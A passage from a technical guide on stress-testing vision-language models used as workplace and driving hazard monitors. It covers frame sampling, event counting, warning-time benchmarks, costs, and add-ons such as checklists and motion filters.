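A model that ignores the order of events may also fail to report that footage is faulty. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tests models on videos with two kinds of tampering. Gemini 2.5 Pro (size unpublished, February 2026) was right 91.3% of the time on visual oddities, such as an inserted object or a colour shift, but only 30.6% of the time on shuffled frames, cuts and reversed actions. Models routinely described such footage as ordinary forward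 motion. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on visual oddities from 19.3% to 56.2% but left its score on timing at about 3%. Software that checks timestamps will detect ten seconds of dropped video far more reliably than the model will.

### Counting simple events

*The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used animations so simple that clutter and bad light couldn't explain an error. They show a ball bouncing off walls, an object blinking, or a diagram switching from one state to the next. Each 24-second clip contains 0 to 12 events, at a rate of 0.5 to 4 per second, and the model has to give the exact number. In August 2026, Gemini 3.6 Flash (size unpublished), viewing the clips at about one frame per second, was right for 19.6% of bouncing-ball clips, 6.4% of blinking clips and 37.1% of state-change clips.

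The sampling formula explains part of this pattern. Each new state stays on screen until the next change, so at one change per second or slower, every state appears in a frame, and Gemini reliably counted as many as 12 changes. At 1.5 changes per second, each state lasts 0.67 seconds and a third of them fall between frames, and Gemini could reliably count no more than two changes. Gemini couldn't reliably count even one blink, which makes no lasting change on screen.

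At four frames per second, the share of clips in which the model counted ball bounces exactly rose from 19.6% to 29.3%. It rose to 68.6% (501 of 730 clips) when Baskar and colleagues supplied only three frames per bounce, one at the bounce and one a tenth of a second either side of it. This is an upper bound, because the model could have divided the number of images by three. It evidently didn't do this consistently, since accuracy was nearly perfect up to five bounces but fell to 57% at eight and almost zero at ten or more. Finding the events was a large part of the difficulty, but keeping track of many of them remained hard even when the model was given the right frames.

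The same frame selection made some models much worse at the state-change task. Gemini's share of exact counts fell from 36.8% to 6.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol (size unpublished) fell from more than 55% with two ordinary frames per second to 8.5% with the selected ones. Baskar and colleagues suggest that the models needed the uneventful frames to keep track of the current state. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters improved from 26.6% to 69.4% on the same task. A builder who wants to save money by sending only eventful frames needs to test this on the model they plan to use.

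A correct count is also weak evidence that a model followed the events. When bounces, blinks or changes were few and slow, Gemini gave the right number in 15.3% of clips while listing times that mostly didn't match the real ones. A tester should therefore ask when each event happened as well as whether it did.

### SpookyBench and its artificial videos

*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) is an older paper often cited in arguments about whether these models can perceive motion at all. It introduced SpookyBench, a set of 451 videos in which every frame looks like random black and white specks. In most of them, the specks inside a hidden word or shape move one way and those outside it move the other way, so the word or shape is visible only when the video plays. People identified about 98% of the hidden contents, and every model tested scored 0%.

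The researchers tested four models (GPT-4o and three Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters) at frame rates from 1 to 30 per second, and all scored 0% at every rate. People also scored 0% at one frame per second, so the task is impossible for anyone at that rate, and they scored only 59% at ten. When the researchers used a classical motion-detection method to draw the edges of the moving regions onto the frames, GPT-4o rose to 59% and Qwen2-VL (7 billion) to 52%, which shows that these models could recognize shapes once the motion had been extracted for them.

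Hardly any camera footage resembles SpookyBench's videos. A forklift has a visible outline in every frame, so a model can locate it in two frames and compare the positions, which SpookyBench prevents. A 0% score on the benchmark therefore doesn't imply that a monitor will miss every moving truck. The newest models in the study are Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The project's page, *SpookyBench* (2026), still describes the failure as common to every modern video model, but there seems to be no published retest on late-2026 models, so whether they have improved is unknown.

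### Longer footage and memory

In *Moment-Video*, the 34 models averaged 22% on videos of 10 to 20 seconds, 17% on those of 20 to 60 seconds, and 4% on those longer than three minutes. Only 21 videos were that long. Frame sampling explains some of the decline, because most models received at most 64 frames. For a three-minute video, that is one frame every 2.8 seconds, so an event lasting 0.54 seconds would appear in a frame only 19% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such limit and still answered only one of the 21 correctly, though Google's service may also use fewer frames per second for long videos.

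Models answer video questions more accurately when they are told when and where to look, which suggests that searching is part of the difficulty. On *VideoZeroBench* (2026), a set of very hard video questions, accuracy rose with this help from 24.8% to 40.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 18.8% to 32.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol (both models' sizes are unpublished). Both models still answered most questions incorrectly.

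Newer models are only slightly better at finding when a described event happens. *FinishStrong* (2026) reports November 2026 results for the average overlap between the time span a model predicts and the correct one, where 100% is a perfect match. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 61.6%, and the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.2% (sizes unpublished).

All of these tests are much shorter than a working shift. A monitor that judges a few seconds of video at a time has no record of earlier events unless other software provides one. It can report that a pallet is blocking an exit, but not that the pallet has been there since nine o'clock, or that someone walked behind the racks and never came out. Giving the model more frames may not solve this, since one robot monitor described earlier missed more unsafe events with 32 frames than with six. Ordinary software can instead keep a log of earlier events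 and add the relevant entries to the prompt.

### Falls, dropped loads and swerves

A fall leaves a person on the floor, often for minutes. The state-change results suggest that a monitor can detect this at one frame per second, because a single frame shows the person on the floor. The monitor may still confuse a fallen worker with one lying down to repair a machine, because only the fall itself distinguishes them, and it lasts about a second.

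A dropped load is similar. The box on the floor stays visible, but the drop is over in 0.6 seconds, so a slow monitor can at best report the drop afterwards. If the load lands out of view or somebody quickly picks it up, the monitor will probably miss the drop.

A swerve is the hardest of the three to detect, because a vehicle that swerves and recovers leaves no visible evidence afterwards. The model has to compare positions across at least three frames, so the poor scores for direction and speed in *TimeBlind* are directly relevant. One frame per second is too slow. Five may be enough to show the movement, but the model could still misinterpret it.

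The percentages don't carry over to live monitoring. A monitor seldom has to give an exact count, and many of the *Moment-Video* questions concern games and screen recordings. But every one of those questions told the model what to look for, whereas a live monitor has to pick out a brief event among hours in which nothing happens. Live monitors would plausibly still gain from sampling faster than once a second, make large errors even when the frames are good enough, and differ from model to model.

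### A test procedure

In the forklift aisle specified earlier, for example, the tester stages a load dropping, a truck swerving and a truck heading for a dummy, and records each event at the camera's full frame rate. Software can then produce most of the variations from these recordings.

1. **Check the frames.** Save exactly what the model receives, after any cap or thinning by the provider. A person who looks only at those frames decides whether they show the hazard. If they don't, the miss is a sampling failure. If they do, the fault lies with the model or its prompt.
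2. **Vary the duration.** Stage events that last 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 seconds. Run each recording ten times at one frame per second, starting the sampling a tenth of a second later each time. The share of runs with a frame inside the event should match the formula. The ten runs still count as one event when calculating recall.
3. **Vary the frame rate.** Compare 1, 2, 5 and 10 frames per second on the same events, and on uneventful footage too, in case extra frames bring extra false alarms. Since several models got worse at the highest rates, the best setting may lie in the middle.
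4. **Change the order.** Play the recordings in reverse and shuffled. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) calls both well-established methods in video testing. Reversing the footage of an approaching truck gives a ready-made matched safe scene, so the monitor should raise an alert only on the original.
5. **Change the speed.** Send the same frames with timestamps twice as far apart, so that a truck moving at 2 m/s appears to move at 1 m/s. Asking the model for the truck's speed shows whether it uses the timestamps. Slowing the video down while sampling it at the old rate would be a different test, because it also gives the model twice as many frames of the event.
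6. **Vary the length.** Place the same ten-second event at the beginning, middle and end of clips lasting 10 seconds, one minute and five minutes, without changing the frame rate. Then test memory directly, for example with a person who walks behind the racks two minutes before a truck arrives.

The pattern of failures then points to a remedy.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
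| Alerts come and go as the sampling start shifts | The event falls between frames | A higher frame rate |
| A person can identify the hazard from the frames, but the monitor stays silent | The model doesn't interpret the frames correctly | Another model or prompt, or a separate motion detector |
| Forward and reversed footage trigger equally many alerts | The model ignores direction | A tracker or distance sensor for hazards that depend on movement |
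| Recall falls in longer clips at the same frame rate | The model fails to find or retain the event | Shorter, overlapping windows and a written log |

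## Testing whether warnings arrive in time to act

A monitor that interprets the frames correctly can still sound its alert after the last moment at which anyone could act. It can also sound too soon, before the footage shows any danger, and then the alert is a guess even if an accident follows. To tell these cases apart, a tester marks two moments in each recording: $r$, the first frame that shows evidence of the risk, and $a$, the frame in which the accident begins. The tester also chooses a minimum lead time $\tau$. A warning at time $w$ is valid if

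$$r \le w \le a - \tau$$

In the forklift aisle specified earlier, the driver needs four seconds between the buzzer and the moment the truck comes within the safety distance, so $a$ is four seconds. Suppose that in one staged approach, the truck and the dummy are visibly on a collision course after 10 seconds, and the truck comes within the safety distance after 20. The deadline for the buzzer is then 16 seconds into the approach.

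| First buzzer | Score | What the driver experiences |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | Too early | A buzzer with no visible danger, much like a false alarm |
| 13 s | Valid | Seven seconds to react and stop |
| 17 s | Too late | Three seconds, one too few |
| None | Missed | No warning |

In their robot study, Farooq and colleagues did not mark when the first sign of danger became visible, and they judged whether a warning was too early by its lead time alone. That rule suits a robot that would otherwise stop for no apparent reason, but it is less suitable for a home camera, because a parent can use every second after a child starts climbing out of a crib.

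### Four measures, from any warning to a correct one

*PaSBench-Video*, the June 2026 benchmark, is the most detailed public test of warning times. It has 259 safe videos and 481 that lead to an accident in driving (201 videos), daily life (201), industrial production (46) or healthcare (33). The researchers tested 13 models under causal viewing, meaning that the models never received future frames. Every 0.3 seconds of video, a model received the latest three seconds, in up to 31 frames, along with its own written notes on earlier footage. It then had to decide whether to warn now.

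The benchmark has four measures, each stricter than the one before. The table shows them for three commercial models (sizes unpublished) with $\tau$ set to one second. Some percentages are calculated from the results for the separate domains.

| Measure | What counts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any detection | Any warning before the deadline, even before the first sign | 93.6% | 80.2% | 35% |
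| Any hit | Any warning between the first sign and the deadline | 81% | 75% | 34% |
| First hit | The first warning falls in that period | 30.8% | 28.1% | 19% |
| Correct first hit | The first warning also names the right source of danger | 20.0% | 14.3% | 14% |
| False alarms | Safe videos with at least one warning | 83% | 46.7% | 27% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result on the strictest measure, at 20.0%. It scored 93.6% for any detection, but this is much less impressive given that it also warned in 83% of the safe videos, which were longer and so gave it more chances to warn. Most of its first warnings before accidents came before there was anything to warn about.

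Across the 13 models, the correlation between the strictest hit rate and the false-alarm rate was 0.64. The researchers conclude that the models differ mainly in how readily they warn, as if they were the same detector set to different thresholds. This is partly right, since Claude Haiku 4.5 warned in only 12% of safe videos and gave a correct first warning for only 3% of accidents.

But the correlation of 0.64 between false-alarm rates and hit rates means that false-alarm rates account for only about 41% of the variation in hit rates. With 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly range from 0.14 to 0.88. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash each gave a correct first warning in 69 of the 481 accident videos, but Opus raised false alarms in 121 safe videos and Flash in 70. A buyer can therefore sometimes get fewer false alarms without getting fewer correct warnings.

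The first-hit measure is poorly suited to live use because it depends on where the recording starts. A monitor that gives one false alarm an hour would seldom give one during a 15-second clip, but over an eight-hour shift its first warning would nearly always be false. The any-hit measure is too lenient, because a monitor that warned continuously would score 100%. A site can avoid both problems by reporting the share of hazards that get a valid warning alongside the number of false alarms per hour.

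Even well-timed warnings were often about the wrong danger. On average, only 57% of a model's first hits identified the right source. In 37% of the 504 failures, the model picked the wrong object of the right type, such as a turquoise bus in the next lane when the danger was a brown car pulling out. In another 34%, it picked the wrong type of object, such as a pedestrian instead of a vehicle. These errors may do little harm if the response to an alert is always to brake, but they could make things worse if the driver has to look somewhere or steer.

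### Why driving looks harder than daily life

Claude Opus 4.7 seems far better at warning of danger in daily-life videos than in driving videos. In the comparison the researchers highlight, its first-hit rate in daily life was 56.2%, and it raised false alarms in 22.7% of safe videos. In driving, its first-hit rate was 6.2%, and it raised false alarms in 81.9% of safe videos. The researchers suggest that the models react to visible activity. An ordinary road is full of moving vehicles and looks much like a road just before a crash, whereas a person at the door at 2:30 in the morning is already unusual.

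The highlighted comparison uses only the collections that also supplied safe videos, which leaves out about half the driving accidents and a third of the daily-life ones. On all the videos, Opus scored 12.4% in driving and 41.3% in daily life. Subtracting one set of results from the other gives Opus's score on the omitted collections.

| Accident videos | Number | Median time from first sign to accident | First hits, Claude Opus 4.7 |
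|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life: home and surveillance cameras | 130 | 11.9 s (home), 4.8 s (surveillance) | 56% |
| Daily life: filmed mishaps (OOPS) | 71 | 2.1 s | 14% |
| Driving: DADA-2000 | 105 | 2.1 s | 18% |
| Driving: Nexar | 96 | 2.5 s | 6% |

When the danger was visible for only about two seconds, Opus did no better in daily life than in driving. Much of the difference between the two settings may therefore come from the length of the warning window.

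A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a program ignores the footage and warns at random on 2% of its decisions, one every 0.3 seconds. If ten seconds pass before the first sign, it has to stay silent through 33 decisions and then warn during the valid period. With $\tau$ at one second, a typical driving clip leaves a valid period of 1.2 seconds, or four decisions, and a typical home-camera clip leaves 10.9 seconds, or 36 decisions. The program's first-hit rates are

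$$0.98^{33}\,(1 - 0.98^{4}) \approx 4\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.98^{33}\,(1 - 0.98^{36}) \approx 27\%$$

The same random program would thus look nearly seven times better on home cameras than on dashcams.

Window length can't explain the false alarms, since a safe video has no window. The amount of activity in a video explains them better, at least for Opus, which averaged 38.9 warnings per safe driving video and 14.0 per safe daily-life video. Gemini 3.1 Pro fits this explanation less well, since it warned in 97% of both the safe driving and the safe surveillance videos, but in only 58% of the safe home-camera videos. The surveillance footage may have been busy too, but the researchers did not measure how much movement the videos contained. A site can test the explanation by comparing false alarms on busy and quiet footage from the same camera.

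### How far the benchmark can be trusted

All 79 industrial and healthcare accident videos are synthetic. The researchers used a video generator, Kling v3 Omni, to remake scenes from industrial-safety animations and to create care-home incidents based on written medical conversations. They prompted it to show a visible build-up before each accident, which real accidents don't always have. These two domains also have no safe videos, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 52% first-hit rate on industrial accidents.

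Annotators had to judge which frame showed the first visible sign, and when unsure they chose the later one. Marking the sign late causes some reasonable warnings to be counted as "too early", although the researchers say the choice protects reasonable warnings. The benchmark may therefore overcount early warnings, its most common timing error, but probably not by enough to explain why 90% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's first warnings in driving came too early.

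The researchers kept a candidate accident video only if Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) and Gemini 3.1 Pro both classified the accident as predictable, avoidable, unintentional and visible after examining three frames. This removed about 70% of the candidates before people reviewed the rest. Dangers that these models fail to recognise are probably underrepresented, which makes the test easier than real life and may favour Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top scorer.

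The strictest measure, which checks whether a warning named the right source, is also the least certain. The paper reports it for all 13 models but describes labels for only five, with one annotator labelling 50 hits from each. There seems to be no published rerun on the leading models of autumn 2026.

### The time a model takes to answer

None of these scores includes the time the models took to answer. The benchmark dates each warning by the last frame the model received, as if the answer had arrived instantly. The researchers measured response times separately on 20 May 2026, and GPT-5.4 mini had the fastest median, at 3.5 seconds.

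In one of the driving videos, a vehicle ahead begins to brake and a cyclist is struck 1.5 seconds later. If GPT-5.4 mini received the first frame of braking and answered correctly in 3.5 seconds, the warning would come two seconds after the collision. Half of the driving accidents happened within 2.2 seconds of the first sign of danger, and half of all 481 accidents happened within 3 seconds. At its typical speed, the fastest model would answer after most of them had happened.

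Valid first warnings, meaning those that came between the first sign of an accident and the accident itself, left a median of 1.7 seconds to act, and 35% left less than one second. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had medians above three seconds. The researchers attribute this to how often the two models warn, since frequent warnings will sometimes fall early in a long window by chance.

A tester who scores recorded video can correct for this by adding the response time to the deadline:

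$$\tau = T_{\text{response}} + T_{\text{required}}$$

where $T_{\text{required}}$ is the lead time for reaction, braking and margin calculated earlier. For GPT-5.4 mini, $\tau$ would be at least 3.5 seconds even if the driver reacted and stopped instantly. The published results go only as far as one second, but they already show a steep decline. Across the 13 models, the average first-hit rate in driving fell from 24.7% with no required lead time to 17.0% at half a second and 10.1% at one second. In daily life, where the windows are longer, it fell only from 30.3% to 24.3%.

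*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) found that smaller, faster models generally scored lower than larger ones on its physical-safety benchmark, in which models must identify the last moment when somebody could have prevented an injury. Some newer designs use a separate model for timing. The one in *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) gives its timing model a new observation every 200 milliseconds.

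### What continuous monitoring costs

The daily cost estimate for one camera given earlier, from *PaSBench-Video*, assumes one query every three seconds, or 28,800 a day. In the accuracy test, the models answered a query every 0.3 seconds, which would come to 288,000 a day. The accuracy figures are therefore for a monitor queried ten times as often as the one in the cost estimate.

| Models | One query every 3 s (published estimate) | One query every 0.3 s (as tested) |
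|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | up to $12,000 a day | up to $120,000 a day |
| Other leading commercial models | over $2,000 a day | over $20,000 a day |
| Open models | $49–109 a day | $490–1,090 a day |

The last column assumes a constant price per query. A site that chose the cheaper schedule couldn't rely on the published hit rates. In a typical driving video, the valid period lasts 1.2 seconds, so a query every three seconds would fall inside it only 40% of the time. The model would also have a tenth as many opportunities to raise a false alarm.

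The method used in the test can't run on the faster schedule live. Each query includes the model's notes from the previous one, so it has to wait for the previous answer. With GPT-5.4 mini, that means a decision about every 3.5 seconds. A builder could leave out the notes and run about 12 queries at once, but that would be a different monitor, and nobody has measured its accuracy.

### Warnings about a household robot's own actions

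*HomeSafe-Bench* (March 2026) tests warnings about what a robot itself is doing, such as putting a sealed container into a microwave. Its 438 videos come from a video generator and a physics simulator. Annotators marked the moment the robot's movement first pointed towards danger, the point of no return (after which harm was highly likely), and the moment of impact. The best period for a warning starts at the first mark and ends 0.2 seconds before the point of no return. The table gives the share of videos in each category.

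| Model | Too early | Best period | Later, but before impact | Missed or after impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, size unpublished | 67% | 15% | 9% | 10% |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 54% | 22% | 15% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1, size unpublished | 38% | 14% | 19% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 11% | 7% | 26% | 55% |

InternVL3.5 had the best result, at 22%. As in the other benchmark, the models that missed few hazards mostly warned too early. Every video contains a hazard, so the test can't measure how often a model would stop a robot that was doing its job properly.

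The timings in the table are less precise than they look. Before resolving their disagreements, two annotators differed by an average of 1.09 seconds on when the danger first became visible, and their agreement was weak (0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They agreed much more closely on the last moment to intervene. The boundary between "too early" and "best period" is therefore less certain than the later boundary, although the researchers had 238 of the videos labelled again.

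The test is also lenient about delay. Each query covered two seconds of video, and the model reported when the danger began. The score uses that reported time, even though the model had already received later frames. A margin of 0.2 seconds before the point of no return leaves almost no time for the model to answer or the robot to brake.

In one of the study's cases, a robot watering a plant spilled water on a radio. The monitor detected the spill and ordered a stop at 2.33 seconds, before the water reached the radio at 2.60 seconds. Delays elsewhere in the system added 1.56 seconds, so the robot didn't stop until 3.89 seconds, when the radio was already wet. Judged only by the timing of the order, this case would count as a success.

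### Newer tests on roads and surveillance cameras

The most recent timing test is by Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*. (They are not the Cui and colleagues who tested models on Chinese building sites.) In October 2026 they published results for 12 models that received one new frame per second and had to reply or stay silent. Two of the tasks concern safety: warning of a collision in dashcam footage and reporting a crime on a surveillance camera. A correct reply at time $t$, when the right moment was $t^*$, earns

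$$s = e^{-0.05\,|t - t^*|}$$

and repeated replies reduce the score. The formula is lenient for collisions. A warning five seconds late, which on most roads means after the crash, still earns 78% of the credit. Five seconds early earns the same.

The researchers also report a stricter version of the score that gives no credit for early replies. GPT-5.6 Luna (size unpublished) was the best model on collisions, scoring 74.6 out of 100 on the lenient version and 56.4 on the strict one. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters fell from 68.8 to 29.2, which means early warnings accounted for much of its lenient score. When GPT-5.6 Luna replied in time to count, it was typically 2.5 seconds late for collisions and 9.6 seconds late for crimes. These delays are in video time and exclude the time the model takes to compute its answer.

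Cui and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, on about 13,000 examples, 600 of them collision warnings. Its lenient collision score more than doubled, from 41.8 to 87.6, but its strict score rose only from 30.9 to 32.9. The model had learned to warn near the right moment, but usually before it. Training encouraged this because the reward also treated early and late warnings alike.

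The collision score doesn't measure whether the trained model would avoid false warnings on an ordinary drive. A model that never warned scored exactly zero, which implies that every dashcam video in the task contained a collision risk. If false or premature warnings are unacceptable at a site, a builder training a monitor for it should include uneventful footage and more heavily penalise warnings that come before the first visible sign of danger.

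Wang, Li and Zhou included safe drives in their tests for *Observe Before You Alert* (September 2026). They adapted the same 4-billion-parameter model for their system. Once a second, it chooses to stay silent, alert the driver or "observe", which postpones the decision and changes which frames the model gets next. They counted an alert as correct if it came in the five seconds before a crash or similar event. The table compares their system with Open-BADAS, a trained detector, and with an inexpensive commercial model. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

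| System | Dangerous videos with an alert | Precision, per second | Recall, per second | Specificity, per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 88% | 19% | 71% | 59% |
| Open-BADAS, trained detector | 88% | 18% | 55% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size unpublished | 71% | 17% | 30% | 81% |

The adapted model recognised more of the seconds that needed an alert than the trained detector did, at about the same specificity. But it signalled an alert in roughly 41% of the seconds that didn't need one. Other software then merges these signals into fewer alerts, and the scores don't measure how many the driver would receive.

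Wang and colleagues combine ranking quality, coverage of dangerous videos, precision and lead time into a single score by multiplying the four and taking the fourth root. The adapted model gets 0.488 and Open-BADAS 0.475. Such a score can hide a serious problem, because halving the precision would lower it by only 16%. Older scores for accident prediction can be worse in this respect. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) points out that they focus on short periods and may not capture false alarms in normal driving.

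### Timing the buzzer in the forklift aisle

For the staged approaches in the aisle, two people should independently mark the first visible sign, using only the camera's footage and without knowing when the monitor warned. If their marks differ by a second, as the annotators' did for the household-robot videos, the tester can score every approach once with the earlier mark and once with the later one. If the monitor passes only with the earlier mark, the tester needs to run more approaches or define the first sign more clearly.

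The tester should record when the buzzer sounds, preferably with a separate camera that captures both the truck and the sound. This measurement includes the delays from waiting for a frame, the network, the model and the electronics. The buzzer must therefore sound at least four seconds before the truck breaks the safety distance, with no separate allowance for response time. The tester should also spread the approaches over the day, because a commercial service may respond more slowly at busy times.

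The tester can estimate how many valid warnings are luck by shifting all the monitor's alerts from a full day of footage by the same random amount of time and scoring them again. The average over a hundred such shifts shows how many approaches the monitor would have caught by warning just as often without regard to the footage. If the monitor gave a valid warning in 24 of 30 approaches and the shifted logs average 20, most of its apparent success comes from frequent warnings. If they average two, the monitor is responding to the approaching truck.

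## Improving the monitor with other sensors, checks and models

If a monitor fails these tests, its builder can wait for a better model or change the system around the current one. The builder can ask the model more structured questions, filter the footage first, compare the scene with what the machine is doing, or read signals from inside the machine. Most of these changes reduce one kind of error but increase another or make the monitor slower.

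### Similar photographs and a checklist

*Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models* (Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual open question about hazards with the narrower question of whether a photograph contains enough evidence to confirm a particular hazard.

One system compares each new building-site photograph with a library of 1,040 labelled ones and gives the VLM the labels of the five most similar. The VLM then uses a checklist to look for ten types of hazard. It may confirm a hazard only if it finds visible signs of unsafe behaviour (a worker near an open edge), an unsafe physical condition (a missing guardrail) and a failed precaution (no barrier). If the VLM confirms a hazard, the system looks up the relevant regulations and a language model writes a report.

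The researchers tested the parts separately with GPT-4V (size unpublished, results from September 2026) on 260 other photographs containing 421 hazards. The last column gives the share of reported hazards with no supporting sign in the photograph.

| Set-up | Precision | Recall | Invented hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 45% | 66% | 55% |
| Structured prompt | 61% | 70% | 34% |
| Structured prompt, majority of five answers | 67% | 72% | 28% |
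| Open question, then a check of the answer | 76% | 71% | 19% |
| Checklist only | 90% | 86% | 8% |
| Similar photographs only | 95% | 90% | 4% |
| Similar photographs and checklist | 98.7% | 89.9% | 1% |
| The same, with regulations and written report | 93.9% | 89.6% | 6% |

The best result, 98.7% precision with an F1 of 0.941, covers only the verification step, not the regulation search or the report. In the report that a safety officer would read, precision is 93.9% and F1 is 0.917. These rates imply about 5 false claims at the verification step and about 25 in the reports, so the writing stage added about 20 hazards that the verification step had not confirmed. Software that copied the confirmed hazards into a fixed template would probably avoid most of these additions.

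In one row of the table, the check appears to raise recall from 66% to 71%. It could only delete hazards from the answer to the open question, which cannot raise recall, so perhaps it started from a fresh set of answers. The gains in the lower rows are too large to be explained this way, but differences of a few points deserve some caution.

The method depends on the library containing photographs of the right type of hazard. For 43 of the 421 hazards, none of the five retrieved photographs showed the right type. The system invented 26% of its claims about those hazards, compared with 4% when the search succeeded. Electrical hazards made up 12% of the test but less than 1% of the library. No scene appeared in both the test and the library, but their photographs came from the same three public collections, so a site with unusual cameras may get poorer matches.

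Recall was 94% on clear pictures and 77% on blurred ones. Orooje and colleagues therefore recommend having a person review poor-quality pictures or retaking them, because the lack of an alert for a blurred picture doesn't mean the scene is safe.

Taken literally, the checklist excludes an open edge with nobody near it, but a safety officer would want to know about that edge before somebody walks over. The VLM's output also didn't always follow the checklist. In one published example, it included both a risk of falling from a scaffold and a statement that no unsafe behaviour was visible.

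The method also worked with other models. It cut invented hazards from 45% to 5% of claims for Gemini 2.5 Pro (size unpublished) and from 59% to 9% for Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. With the library and checklist, the small model invented far fewer hazards than the large one did without them. The full process took 3.6 seconds per picture on average, compared with 2.1 seconds for the open question. The slowest 5% took at least 6 seconds, so the method is fast enough for inspection rounds but too slow for stopping a truck.

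### Describing the scene before judging it

*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) presents SAVANT, a method that checks pictures taken from cars for familiar objects in the wrong context, such as traffic lights on the back of a lorry. The VLM first answers four queries, describing the road, the signs and signals, the moving objects, and the weather and light. In a fifth query, it receives the picture again with all four descriptions and must decide whether anything is out of place.

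The study covers 33 models, but most received only a plain yes-or-no question. Their recall ranged from 16% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 82% for Mistral Small 3.1, with GPT-5 at 77% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 38%. Half the test pictures were anomalous, so specificity can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall. The researchers tried SAVANT on five models. The SAVANT columns show results with automatically tuned prompts.

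| Model | Plain: recall | Plain: specificity | SAVANT: recall | SAVANT: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, size unpublished | 62% | 84% | 90% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 64% | 86% | 84% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 53% | 71% | 75% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 48% | 62% | 65% | 55–63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 29% | 71% | 45% | 73% |

Brusnicki and colleagues report an average gain in recall of about 18.5 percentage points. Gemini's improvement is real, because it caught more anomalies without raising more false alarms. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 22 points of recall but lost 14 of specificity, so much of its gain may come from a lower threshold for reporting anomalies. The smallest model gained one point before the prompt tuning. The comparison may also favour Gemini, because the same Gemini model drafted the labels, which people then corrected.

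Gemini took 17.8 seconds to answer five queries about each picture. To get a faster monitor, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on their labelled pictures. It answered a single question in 0.08 seconds, with 91% recall and about 97% specificity. The training and test pictures came from the same collection, so those rates may not hold on another vehicle's camera. SAVANT also judges one picture at a time, so it can't detect movement.

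### A cheap filter before the VLM

A VLM that examines every frame of an empty corridor wastes nearly all its computing time. *Cerberus* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts two filters that need little computation ahead of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. The first filter drops a frame if hardly any pixels have changed since the previous one. The second uses CLIP, which matches pictures with text, to compare the remaining frames with rules for normal behaviour in that scene, which the system derived from uneventful footage, and with 339 general action labels.

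CLIP picks the five descriptions closest to the frame. The system adds the similarity scores of the normal rules among them and subtracts those of the action labels. If the total is low, it sends the frame to the VLM. The VLM describes the frame, and a text model compares that description with the same rules.

If the filter takes $T_F$ seconds per frame, the VLM takes $T_V$ and a share $\rho$ of frames gets through, the average time per frame is

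$$T = T_F + \rho\,T_V$$

On the researchers' hardware, CLIP took 0.084 seconds per frame and the VLM took 0.848 seconds. If CLIP passed 10% of frames to the VLM, the average would be 0.169 seconds per frame, five times faster than the VLM alone. The motion filter saves more time because it drops frames before CLIP processes them. On footage in which 1% of frames were anomalous, the two filters cut the total processing time from 14.6 hours to 0.69 hours. The researchers made this footage by duplicating normal frames, so the filters may pass more frames to the VLM from a real camera with more varied normal scenes.

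The "97.2% accuracy" that Zheng and colleagues advertise compares the system's AUC with that of a slower method, and is not the share of correct judgements. The system detected 48% of anomalous frames on ShanghaiTech and 41% on a second campus collection.

A hazard that the filter drops is lost for good, so the recall of the whole cascade is

$$R = R_F \times R_V$$

where $R_F$ is the share of hazards that pass the filter and $R_V$ is the share of those that the later stages catch. The researchers set the filter to keep at least 95% of anomalous frames. With $R_F$ at 95% and $R$ at 48%, the later stages caught only about 51% of the anomalous frames that reached them. A perfect VLM would raise recall to 95% and no further.

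Most of the misses in this test came after the motion filter, but at another site the filter itself could easily cause most of them. It kept more than 99.8% of anomalous frames in both collections because nearly all the anomalies involved movement. Once a pallet is in front of a fire exit, it changes no pixels, and neither does an unconscious worker, so the filter would keep dropping the frames that show them. The mine monitor's filter for people has a similar weakness.

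A builder can reduce the number of hazards missed because of the filter by also sending the VLM one frame a minute, whether or not the filter selects it. This adds only 480 queries in an eight-hour shift, and a lasting hazard such as a blocked exit will still be there when the next frame is sent. A reviewer can also check a random sample of the dropped frames to estimate $R_F$ at the site.

### Observers beside the driving system

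In a vehicle, the VLM can run alongside the driving software instead of inside it. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes an observer that checks the road once or twice a second and hands control to a fail-safe system when it detects something abnormal. The driving software still handles ordinary braking and steering, so the observer can take half a second to respond to dangers that develop over several seconds.

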